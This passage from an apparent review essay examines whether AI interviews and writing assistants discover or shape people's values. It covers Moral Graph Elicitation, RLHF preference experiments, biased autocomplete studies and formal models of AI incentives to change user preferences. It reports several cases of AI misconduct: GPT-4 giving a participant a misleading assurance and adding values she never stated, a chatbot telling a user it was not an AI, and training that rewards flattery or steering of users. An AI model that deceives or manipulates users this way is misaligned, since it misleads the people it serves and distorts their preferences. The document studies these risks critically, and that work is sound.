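The same interview shows how much GPT-4 can contribute to a card. The participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When GPT-4 asked about the participant's own experience, she said she had been scared and worried. Under the resulting card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs and pay attention to feelings of "loyalty and blessing", neither of which she had mentioned.

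She said the card was exactly right, but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, but she still said no. GPT-4 then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value.

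The published card omits her condition. GPT-4's assurance was also misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted the graph to shape one model for everyone. Her approval is therefore poor evidence that she wanted ChatGPT to follow this card. The card may reflect part of what she values, but it leaves out the part that conflicts most with other people's values. If other interviews went the same way, some of the agreement in the graph comes from how GPT-4 wrote the cards.

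Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the interview is meant to get past people's first answers. A slogan may come from social pressure, and questions about past choices make it harder for people to claim a value they have never acted on. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that participants felt the cards represented what they cared about better than their earlier answers did. This is a reasonable defence of follow-up questions, and many people probably did recognise a value they already held. But a polished card would also look better than a hasty first message if it had introduced a new value.

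Two other results fit either explanation. About 71 percent of participants said the process clarified their thinking, which could mean that they found words for a value they already held or formed a new one. After the program merged duplicate cards, 95 percent said their card represented them well. This could mean that many people share the same values, or that people readily accept a well-written card.

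*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), whose authors include all three researchers behind Moral Graph Elicitation, raises this problem. When a system records values as ordinary text after a long conversation, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The paper argues that a more structured format helps. The card's format excludes some kinds of statement, such as slogans, but it cannot show whether a statement it allows came from the participant or from GPT-4.

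A blind comparison would provide better evidence. *AI and My Values* (2026) had people compare charts of their values with "anti" versions before they learned which was which. Researchers could likewise show each participant their own card next to an equally polished one from someone who gave the opposite opening answer. If participants often approved of both, their approval would be weak evidence that a card describes their values.

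Even if she picked the right card, she might have adopted the value during the interview, so researchers would also need to measure her values beforehand. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a values questionnaire before and after conversations about personal dilemmas, and reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus.

### Does "wiser" carry a hidden standard?

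GPT-4 wrote each story to make a character's change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. They did not apply the researchers' definition of "wiser" directly, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have used the word in the intended sense.

In the story about astronomy, discipline is exhausting and curiosity is productive. An equally plausible story could follow someone who drops every hobby after a month, then learns through discipline to finish something. If readers also called that person wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Researchers could check this by randomly giving people stories that favor either curiosity or discipline.

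The researchers list this kind of bias as a limitation and suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute also hopes that a more capable future AI could extend the graph with its own moral reasoning, provided that an AI cannot make just any change of values sound good. It would be worth testing that condition with GPT-4 before relying on it for a more persuasive system.

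The researchers respond to the charge of a hidden standard mainly by saying that they set rules for the form of a value but leave its content to the participants. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. This reply has some merit, since nobody told the participants to prefer curiosity to discipline, and the graph has no arrow where they disagreed about the direction. In the first analysis, such disagreement eliminated only 2 of the 71 arrows that had enough votes.

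But the rules about form also exclude some content. Klingefjord and colleagues define an ideological statement as one that justifies one social or political order over another. The prompt they used to detect such statements also covers strong moral judgements about other people's lives. The woman who called abortion murder was making such a judgement, based on what she believes God commands. For her, a card that helps all users follow their own religion leaves out the main point, which is that her religion is true.

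The idea of a more comprehensive value also favours people who want to balance competing concerns over those who think one concern overrides the rest. This may be a sensible standard for a chatbot that serves people of every religion and none, but it is a moral position, and participants who reject it have no way to vote against it. Moral Graph Elicitation gives authority to the value on the card, but Kanwal and Tran point out that people have preferences at several levels, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

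### Attempts to train a model

To train a chatbot on the graph, a developer could have a program identify the context of each message and retrieve the highest-ranked card for that context. People or a language model would then score possible replies by how well they follow the card's list, and the developer would train a reward model on the scores. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model.

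Little has been published since then about how that went. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord promised a dataset, a trained model, an evaluation by paid workers and an academic paper. The final grant report gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model that marks parts of its answers with the consideration behind them. These considerations look like lines from a values card, but they come from conversations that a language model generated. The model's description does not mention the participants' graph and includes no evaluation. According to the description, there is no accompanying paper.

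*Full-Stack Alignment*, the main follow-up, applies the same idea of a value to AI agents, markets and democratic institutions. Edelman and colleagues describe this research as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They note that Moral Graph Elicitation does not include producing replies from the winning values. They also leave open whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation. None of these projects reports a test of whether people who approved of the cards would also approve of a chatbot trained to follow them.

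## Experiments on whether elicitation changes the answers

A person's approval of a values card does not show whether she already held the value or has just adopted it. Researchers can learn more by varying how a system asks and checking whether people's answers change. Li and colleagues found no overall shift in the GATE study, but they were not trying to cause one. Researchers who have tried to shift people's answers have often succeeded.

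### Two ways to compare paths

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's comparisons train a reward model, which then trains the AI system. If the system acts in several steps, as a robot does, people compare short clips of its behaviour, and the developer has to assume how they choose between them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can get people to choose in the assumed way.

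Most developers assume that people go by partial return, which is the number of points gained within the clip. In a rival model, people go by regret, which is the number of points that the moves in the clip throw away compared with the best possible play:

regret = best score possible from the start − (points gained so far + best score still possible from the end of the clip)

The researchers used a game in which a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In an invented example, the van starts five moves from the destination, and three coins lie in the opposite direction. The van can collect each coin only once, so the best possible score from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip, the van moves three steps away from the destination and collects a coin on each, while in the other it moves three steps towards the destination.

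| Clip | Points so far | Best score still possible | Best final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the coins | 0 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 42 | 3 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

The route with the coins scores 3 points higher on partial return, while the direct route scores 3 points higher on regret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3-point lead means that people pick the higher-scoring route about 95 percent of the time, so the two models predict opposite choices. If most people pick the direct route and the developer assumes partial return, the reward model can fit their choices only by learning that coins are bad.

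### Changing the answers on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants how the game awards points, then randomly assigned them to different versions of the comparison task. In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return, another saw each path's regret, and a third saw only the paths. Nobody told participants to use the figures. A real developer could not show these figures, because calculating them requires the reward function the developer is trying to learn.

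In the second, more practical experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them feedback on practice comparisons, and told them how not to choose. For example, they told people learning partial return not to favor a path on the grounds that the van might do better later. In a follow-up, they gave people the same training, then had them compare paths in a different game, which involved a spaceship.

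The third experiment changed only the question. The researchers asked the comparison group, "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third group which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret.

The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each model, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers were trying to influence.

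| Experiment | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing the figures and training people both worked, except that regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired, and those who had learned regret did report more trouble concentrating. The new question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points but had no significant effect on regret. In all four experiments, the comparison group was already closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for improvement on regret.

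The wording of a question can also have an unintended effect. In one version of the game, tunnels drop the van at a random place, so a good decision can end badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as the points it gained. The question did not significantly move people towards the intended model, but it did move them towards the regret model, which is based on the quality of the decision rather than on luck.

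These groups are very small, and the significance tests treat every comparison as independent, although each person made about 50. The researchers also replaced people who failed a comprehension test on the game, including 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the comparison group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret. After such uneven removals, the groups may differ despite random assignment, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The large effect of showing people the figures is the most reliable result.

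### Preferences or only their expression

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave what a person wants (her reward function) unchanged and change only how she uses it to answer. This is easier to believe in their experiment than it would be elsewhere, because everyone had learned the same points for coins and moves. Participants were judging how well the van pursued a goal that the researchers had set, so their own wishes mattered little.

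A survey after the training supports the claim. The researchers asked how often people had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, even though people in both groups followed their rule in about 75 percent of their choices. People can evidently learn to answer by a rule that they only half accept, so a developer would be mistaken to treat those answers as the people's own views.

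The effect of the new question is also easier to explain than the effect of wording in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where both versions described the same outcomes. Someone who prefers the direct route can truthfully say that the coin route has better immediate outcomes, because that is a different question. Her answers conflict only if the developer records both as "preferred". On this view, the more specific question is just a clearer instruction, and "Which path do you prefer?" was already ambiguous.

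This is a good defence as long as the developer remembers which question people answered. The researchers wanted people's answers to match the model because this can help a system learn the right points, and it usually did. But training people to use partial return made the learned reward function worse, even though their answers fit the model better. The researchers think this happened because rewards are hard to identify under that model. For instance, if both clips have three moves, adding a point to every move raises both totals equally, so the comparison cannot show whether a move earns or loses points.

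In ordinary use, nobody gives people a list of points. A person may be working out what she values while she answers, so a rule about how to answer could affect what she concludes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people change their answers when they know they are training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. So even a carefully worded question may not reveal what someone would choose for herself.

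### An AI's account of a person's values

*AI and My Values* studied people with much more at stake personally. Its 20 participants, all in their twenties, texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and its instructions told it to behave like a curious friend but didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about things like work, food and their partners.

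The researchers then interviewed each person using the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, or VAPT. Its three parts present an AI's attempts to extract a person's values from the chats, answer questions as that person would, and explain its conclusions. In the last part, the AI filled in a standard questionnaire of 57 statements on the participant's behalf and gave a reason for each answer. Participants had already filled in the same questionnaire themselves.

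On a scale from 1 to 6, the AI's answers were within one point of the participant's own 63.6 percent of the time. This is a loose measure of accuracy, since an AI that answered 4 to everything would be within a point whenever someone answered 3, 4 or 5. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers and five preferred the AI's.

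At the end, 13 participants, including any who already held this view at the start, agreed that AI can understand human values, while only seven thought that AI can have them. Between the surveys before and after, participants' opinions changed most on how helpful chatbots are for understanding one's own thoughts and feelings.

### Persuaded by a weak reason

One participant had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about wanting his country to be secure and stable. The AI, answering for him, gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

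The researchers see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Their interpretation is convincing because the AI gave such a weak reason. People rarely tell a friend that they value a stable country, just as healthy people rarely mention valuing their health. He may have overstated his view in the questionnaire and then corrected it, but the AI had no evidence of that.

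Other changes look more like improvements. Some participants realized they had misread a questionnaire statement and said they would now answer it as the AI had. One woman had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it 2. She accepted that she cared about nature but was doing little to help it. That distinction is useful, although a person can value something without acting on it.

Participants did not accept all of the AI's conclusions. The AI inferred that one man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and he called this "super forced". Another rejected the claim that he wanted power over people, which the AI had inferred from his habit of teasing the chatbot with questions. Both could dispute a specific piece of evidence, which is harder to do when the AI draws an inference from something a person never said.

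Approval was also a poor test of accuracy for at least one person. In the second part of the interview, participants rated unlabelled answers that either imitated them or expressed what the AI took to be the opposite of their views. One participant gave both the top rating and said they were not contradictory. On average, participants easily told the two apart, rating the imitations 4.8 out of 6 and the opposites 2.3 on questions they had written themselves.

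### What a study without a control group can show

The study shows that an AI's explanation can lead someone to doubt a considered answer, and it gives a good idea of what that looks like. It cannot show how often this happens or how much of the doubt is due to the explanation. Someone who rereads a questionnaire statement an hour later may change their answer anyway, and a participant talking to a researcher on Zoom may agree out of politeness. Nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

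The blind ratings are stronger evidence because each person compared several versions of the AI's answers. They show that the AI learned something real about most participants, but they don't show whether it persuaded them.

A small change would have made the study much more informative. The AI could have argued for a score two points above the participant's own on some randomly chosen statements, and two points below on others. If participants moved towards the AI's score in both cases, its arguments would be causing the change. If they moved only when the AI relied on good evidence from their chats, that would suggest it was correcting them.

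The researchers warn about "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot seems caring and understanding but uses this to steer people or get information out of them. A system could represent someone's values perfectly and still act against her interests. They argue that people are less able to protect themselves from this than from human manipulation, because people can often guess what another person is after and read their face, whereas a chatbot's objectives are hidden in its training. A chatbot also has no reputation or friendship to lose.

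Day had no hidden purpose, so this warning is a prediction rather than a finding. Human manipulators also often succeed, including in writing. But the concern is reasonable, because Day's friendliness was misleading even though no one planned it. In one published excerpt, it tells a participant, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day".

The researchers recommend letting users see a chatbot's reasoning so that they can work out its intentions. This fits badly with their own results, since written reasoning persuaded the man to doubt his answer. Their other suggestions seem more useful. An AI could ask people what they think before giving its own view, present reasons for and against its conclusion, and link each claim to the messages it comes from. The statement about a stable country would have had no message to link to, and the man might have noticed.

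### Writing assistants with opinions

The best evidence that an AI can shift people's views while they express them comes from experiments with autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to write alone, with an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, or with one that suggested text against it. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant requested a continuation from GPT-3, an early language model, and the writer could accept it word by word or ignore it.

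The researchers gave GPT-3 hidden instructions on which side to take. At first it stopped following them when writers argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. They wanted to find out how much influence was possible, so their results provide little evidence about an assistant with a mild slant. They also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have fixed views.

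Then 500 other people judged the opinions expressed in the texts. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say they held its opinion in a survey afterwards, when it was no longer making suggestions. This suggests that they weren't just accepting convenient sentences they didn't believe.

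GPT-3 is now long out of date, but later work found the same effect on more contentious subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote. People's attitudes in the survey again moved towards the assistant's position.

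According to a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the average shift was roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If this is right, half the people could have moved by one point, or one in eight could have moved from one end of the scale to the other. The average doesn't distinguish between these very different kinds of influence.

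Most participants did not notice the slant. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about it, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. This is evidence against relying on disclaimers, and against the idea that people can correct for an influence once they are told about it.

### Why writing with an assistant changes views

According to Digital Watch, the assistant's suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This suggests that the assistant did more than give people arguments they had not considered. Digital Watch attributes the difference to people having in effect written the biased views themselves. Psychologists have long known that expressing a view can make a person believe it more.

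This explanation is probably incomplete, because Particle.news reports that views shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that could affect them too. Writers who see inline suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and judge and develop the AI's ideas instead. A woman writing about school tests might reject a suggested sentence about fairness and still spend the rest of her paragraph on fairness, when she would otherwise have written about how anxious tests made her son.

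If so, the same thing could happen in preference elicitation. A shopper who describes the boots she wants in a text box with autocomplete would be in nearly the same position as these writers. An assistant that drafts a summary of people's tastes, or offers them three openings for a speech, also gives them something to react to before they have searched their own memories.

The comparison has limits. The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong slant, while a developer of an elicitation system usually wants to learn the user's view. People had little to lose by giving a different opinion in a survey, whereas a shopper has to live with the boots she buys. The surveys came right after a single writing task, so they do not show whether the new opinions lasted until the next day.

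### A design that separates discovery from shaping

The writing experiments already include random assignment, opposite slants and a group with no assistant. To apply the same approach to elicitation, researchers would need to use interviews, have people make real choices, and check again weeks later. First-time buyers of hiking boots would suit this well:

1. **Assign people at random.** One interviewer asks mostly about wet ground and blisters, another mostly about weight and hot feet, and a third covers both equally. All three state only accurate facts. A fourth group has no interview.
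2. **Offer everyone the same choice.** People choose from the same boots with the same descriptions, and they cannot look back at the interview.
3. **Repeat the choice six weeks later.** People choose from a new but similar selection. They then receive a pair they picked in one of the two rounds, chosen by lot, so they have a reason to choose carefully both times and nobody has worn the boots in between.
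4. **Have half of each group skip the first choice.** Making a choice can itself strengthen a preference. If only the people who chose twice still differ after six weeks, they may just be sticking to their earlier choice.

The pattern of choices would then indicate what the interviews did.

| First choice | Six weeks later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All groups agree, including the one without an interview | They still agree | People already had the preference |
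| Interviewed groups agree with each other but not with the group without an interview | The same | The interviews helped people form a preference that did not depend on the slant |
| Groups with different interviewers differ | They agree | The interviewer influenced people briefly |
| Groups with different interviewers differ | They still differ | The interviewer had a lasting influence |

Suppose that 70 of 100 people choose waterproof boots after questions about wet ground, and 40 of 100 do after questions about hot feet. Leaving chance aside, at least 30 of every 100 people would have chosen differently if they had talked to the other interviewer. The number could be higher, because some people may react against the slant and offset others who follow it. Giving a random half of the participants a short questionnaire beforehand would help identify these people without the questionnaire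 influencing everyone.

If the figures six weeks later are 58 and 52, the remaining gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap that size, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. That is far more than any of the interview studies had, which may be one reason they haven't settled the question.

Agreement between the groups would suggest that the interviews discovered people's preferences, but only if the slants were strong enough to have had an effect. If the same language model conducts all the interviews, the three interviewers may also share a bias that comparing them can't reveal, such as making expensive boots sound sensible. The group without an interview helps detect such a bias, and so would using a human interviewer or one built on a different model.

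The design also raises an ethical problem, because researchers could not explain the slant until after the second choice and would leave people under its influence for six weeks. Explaining it then might not undo the influence, if explanations work as badly as warnings did in the writing experiments. It would therefore be better to run the study on a low-stakes choice, such as which boots to buy, than on surgery or voting.

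### Why a difference does not show which choice is better

Lasting divergence would show that the interviewer influenced what people wanted, but not that either group had chosen badly. The questions about wet ground would have helped someone who walks in bogs, while someone who hikes on dry paths in summer would have been better off hearing about hot feet. Choosing the same boots as the group without an interview wouldn't show that a person had chosen well either, because those buyers may know nothing about boots.

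To find out which result is better, researchers need a standard from outside the comparison. They could give some people both slanted interviews, in random order, and see which boots those people choose. If the order makes no difference, the choices at least reflect both sets of facts. Researchers could also test for reflective endorsement by revealing the slant and asking people whether they stand by their choice, or ask them after a season of walking whether they would buy the same boots again.

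None of these standards is perfect. People who have had both interviews may still lack a fact that neither interviewer mentioned. Someone who learned to dread wet socks may be delighted with heavy waterproof boots because her feet stayed dry, even though the path was dry.

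## Formal models of an AI that can change what its user wants

Before her interview, a buyer who now loves her heavy waterproof boots might have called them a waste of money. A developer who wants an assistant to satisfy this buyer has to decide which opinion counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically and compares eight ways of deciding, none of which works well in every case.

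### From a fixed reward to a changing one

The usual model of an AI that acts in several steps is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the points for that step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total over H steps, where H is called the horizon:

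Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

For a news app, s_t could be the articles available on day t, a_t the ones the app shows, and R how much the reader likes them. R stays the same however long she uses the app.

Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, drops this assumption by adding a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes everything about the reader that affects her judgements, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function now covers the reader as well as the world:

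T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Today's articles can therefore change how she judges tomorrow's. Any R_θ can score any step, so the model can also represent what she thinks today of an article she would love next month.

To compare policies, the developer needs a formula U(ξ) that scores a trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states, cognitive states and actions. The choice of formula determines whose judgement counts.

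### Ten days with a news app

Suppose the reader likes long reports about science. For ten days, the app can either leave her taste alone or nudge her towards celebrity gossip. If it leaves her alone, she gains 6 points a day by her original standard. If it nudges her, she comes to enjoy gossip and gains 9 points a day by her new standard, but only 2 by her original one.

| Standard | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
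|---|---|---|
| Her own at the time | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Her initial one | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

An app will nudge the user to change what she wants if it maximises reward as she feels it at the time, but not if it goes by her initial preferences.

These totals assume that her taste changes immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' version, she would judge the first day by her old standard, so nudging would earn 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 points, which is still more than 60. The delay changes which option scores higher only if the app plans no more than two days ahead. Over two days, nudging earns 11 points against 12, but over three days it earns 20 against 18.

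Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple models with two reward functions and a permanent change. If the change raises the average reward per step by some fixed amount, influencing the person is the best policy once the horizon is long enough. A larger initial loss of reward only means that the horizon must be longer.

Short horizons also cause problems because they give an app no incentive to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. This was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

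Now suppose the app nudges her towards difficult history essays instead of gossip. At first they bore her and are worth 2 points a day. Once she learns to follow them, they are worth 9, and she is glad the app introduced her to them. The numbers are the same as before, so a developer who goes by her initial preferences has to block this change too.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two invented people. Bob hates conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she will want it to. Both examples use the same rewards. Before the person changes, doing nothing is worth 10 points and influencing the person is worth −100. Afterward, doing nothing is worth −100 and influencing the person is worth 100.

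Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can recommend both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Telling them apart requires information the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues add that even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have a good reason for wanting to be left alone.

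### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

The table shows the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare, and what each implies for the reader if her taste would stay the same without the app.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Result for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her current self at each step | Nudge |
| Myopic reward | Her current self, for the next step only | Leave alone |
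| Initial reward | Her self at the start | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Her self at the end | Nudge |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer selects | Depends on the self |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current self, but the AI may not change how her preferences develop | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | All her possible selves | Leave alone |

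**The current self.** Real-time reward can favour influence that every self would rather avoid. Suppose that in one cognitive state a man gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in another he gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. He would rather be left alone in both. But constant influence keeps him in the second state and earns 20 points per step instead of 5. Adding up the points assumes that different selves score on the same scale, which is doubtful.

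Myopic reward prevents the AI from planning to influence the user over a long period, but it still allows clickbait. It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. For example, a video site may choose each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the site keeps retraining on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

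Initial reward, which judges every outcome by the preferences a person started with, can favor keeping those preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this measure is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every month might not help, because he would say he was happy as he was.

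An AI that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because his former self wanted him to write poetry.

Final reward ignores everything the person thought before the end, so the AI is free to change her in whatever way produces the best final evaluation. With a privileged reward, the developer could use the preferences of an idealised self, such as what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put her in that state and ask her. If the developer chooses one of her real selves instead, they have to decide for themselves which self's preferences should count, which was the original question.

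Two objectives use the user's life without the AI as their baseline. Natural shifts reward lets the reader's standards mature as they would have done anyway, which avoids some lock-in. But it gives the AI no credit for helping her develop further, and it doesn't protect the poet, whose ambition would have lasted without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how preferences develop, which in most of the examples leaves the AI no option but to do nothing.

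Both notions also require a clear definition of "without the AI." For a shopping assistant, it might mean an ordinary shop page, which influences buyers by what it displays first.

**Every self.** ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every self considers it at least as good as inaction:

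EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standard of θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Pareto efficiency rules out any policy that the developer could improve for one self without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

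Such agreement is rare. The reader's present self gives the history essays 20 points against 60, which is enough to veto them. ParetoUD also leaves Bob, Diana and the would-be poet unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their handful of toy examples shows that each notion can fail, but not how often it would, and a ninth notion might do better. The problem shown by comparing Bob and Diana is harder to avoid, because it applies to any formula that uses the same information. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

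### Which notions current training methods resemble

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count a click or a minute of viewing as reward when it happens. Their objective is therefore closest to real-time reward, and it gives them an incentive to make people easier to engage.

For language models, whether standard RLHF resembles final reward or myopic reward depends on what counts as a step. An annotator reads a whole answer and then judges it. If each token is a step, this resembles final reward, because the annotator's opinion after reading the answer decides the score. If each reply is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training usually considers only the next reply. Either way, an answer that wins the annotator over by flattery or false confidence scores well, so training creates an incentive to influence the annotator, who is usually not the user.

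Carroll and colleagues also discuss GATE. If a developer used it to learn what someone wants, then trained a chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations, the result would resemble the initial reward objective. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them. The incentive to do so would come from the later training, since GATE's interviews only produce predictions.

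Held-out choices made after an interview also reflect what people want by the end of it, so training an interviewer to predict them can reward it for influencing people. Using choices made before the interview would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise an interviewer that taught a buyer about soles and then correctly predicted her new preference.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are loose. The comparisons assume, among other things, that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the information it has, and that everyone's preferences change in the same way. If such assumptions don't hold, a reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many cognitive states, and the mixture is in effect a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

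An incentive to influence people's preferences also doesn't guarantee an effect on them. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Real systems are rarely optimal, so the presence of this incentive does not predict how often training will lead to such a policy. The experiments with slanted writing assistants show that an AI can shift people's views, but the researchers built in the slant.

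### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences change but object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They regard influence as unavoidable and not necessarily bad, so they propose to regulate it. This requires a more detailed description of what can change, and they divide preferences into four layers:

- **Short-term wants:** the boot buyer is tired of shopping and would like to take the prettiest pair.
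- **Instrumental goals:** she needs dry feet on a walking holiday.
- **Identity:** she thinks of herself as a vegetarian.
- **Values:** she cares about the welfare of animals.

Their formal model comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time. The interview at step t has five parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the boot interview |
|---|---|---|
| x_t | State of the world | The boots in stock and her holiday plans |
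| θ_t | Her preferences, in all four layers | She wants dry feet but no leather |
| b_t | Her beliefs about the world | She thinks all waterproof boots are leather |
| a_t | The AI's action | It recommends a pair |
| m_t | The structure of the interaction | It asks about wet ground before weight |

The first three change together, with probabilities that depend on all five:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

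In a DR-MDP, θ can include beliefs. Here beliefs are separate from θ, so we can distinguish a buyer who has learned a fact from one whose taste has changed. Separating a_t from m_t is also useful because designers often decide how an assistant asks its questions, while training determines what it recommends.

The AI then tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, using only policies that meet five requirements. Kanwal and Tran call these requirements "meta-preferences", a term they take from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They do not claim these are the only correct meta-preferences, and they think a system with little lasting influence may not need such a detailed model.

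### Measuring the requirements in an interview

Kanwal and Tran suggest mathematical measures for most of the requirements but leave open how to collect the data. In an elicitation dialogue, collecting it mostly means adding questions or comparison groups.

Inner coherence means that the four layers don't pull in different directions too much. If D_coh measures their disagreement at each step, the total must stay below a tolerance ε_coh:

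Σ γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, x_t, b_t) ≤ ε_coh

The factor γ is at most 1 and can give later conflicts less weight. An interviewer could ask the buyer to rank three styles of boot by what she feels like buying, then separately by how well they suit her holiday, her idea of herself and her values. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures, including Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of options two rankings put in the opposite order. If she ranks the boots A, B, C by what she feels like buying and C, B, A by her values, all three pairs of options are reversed.

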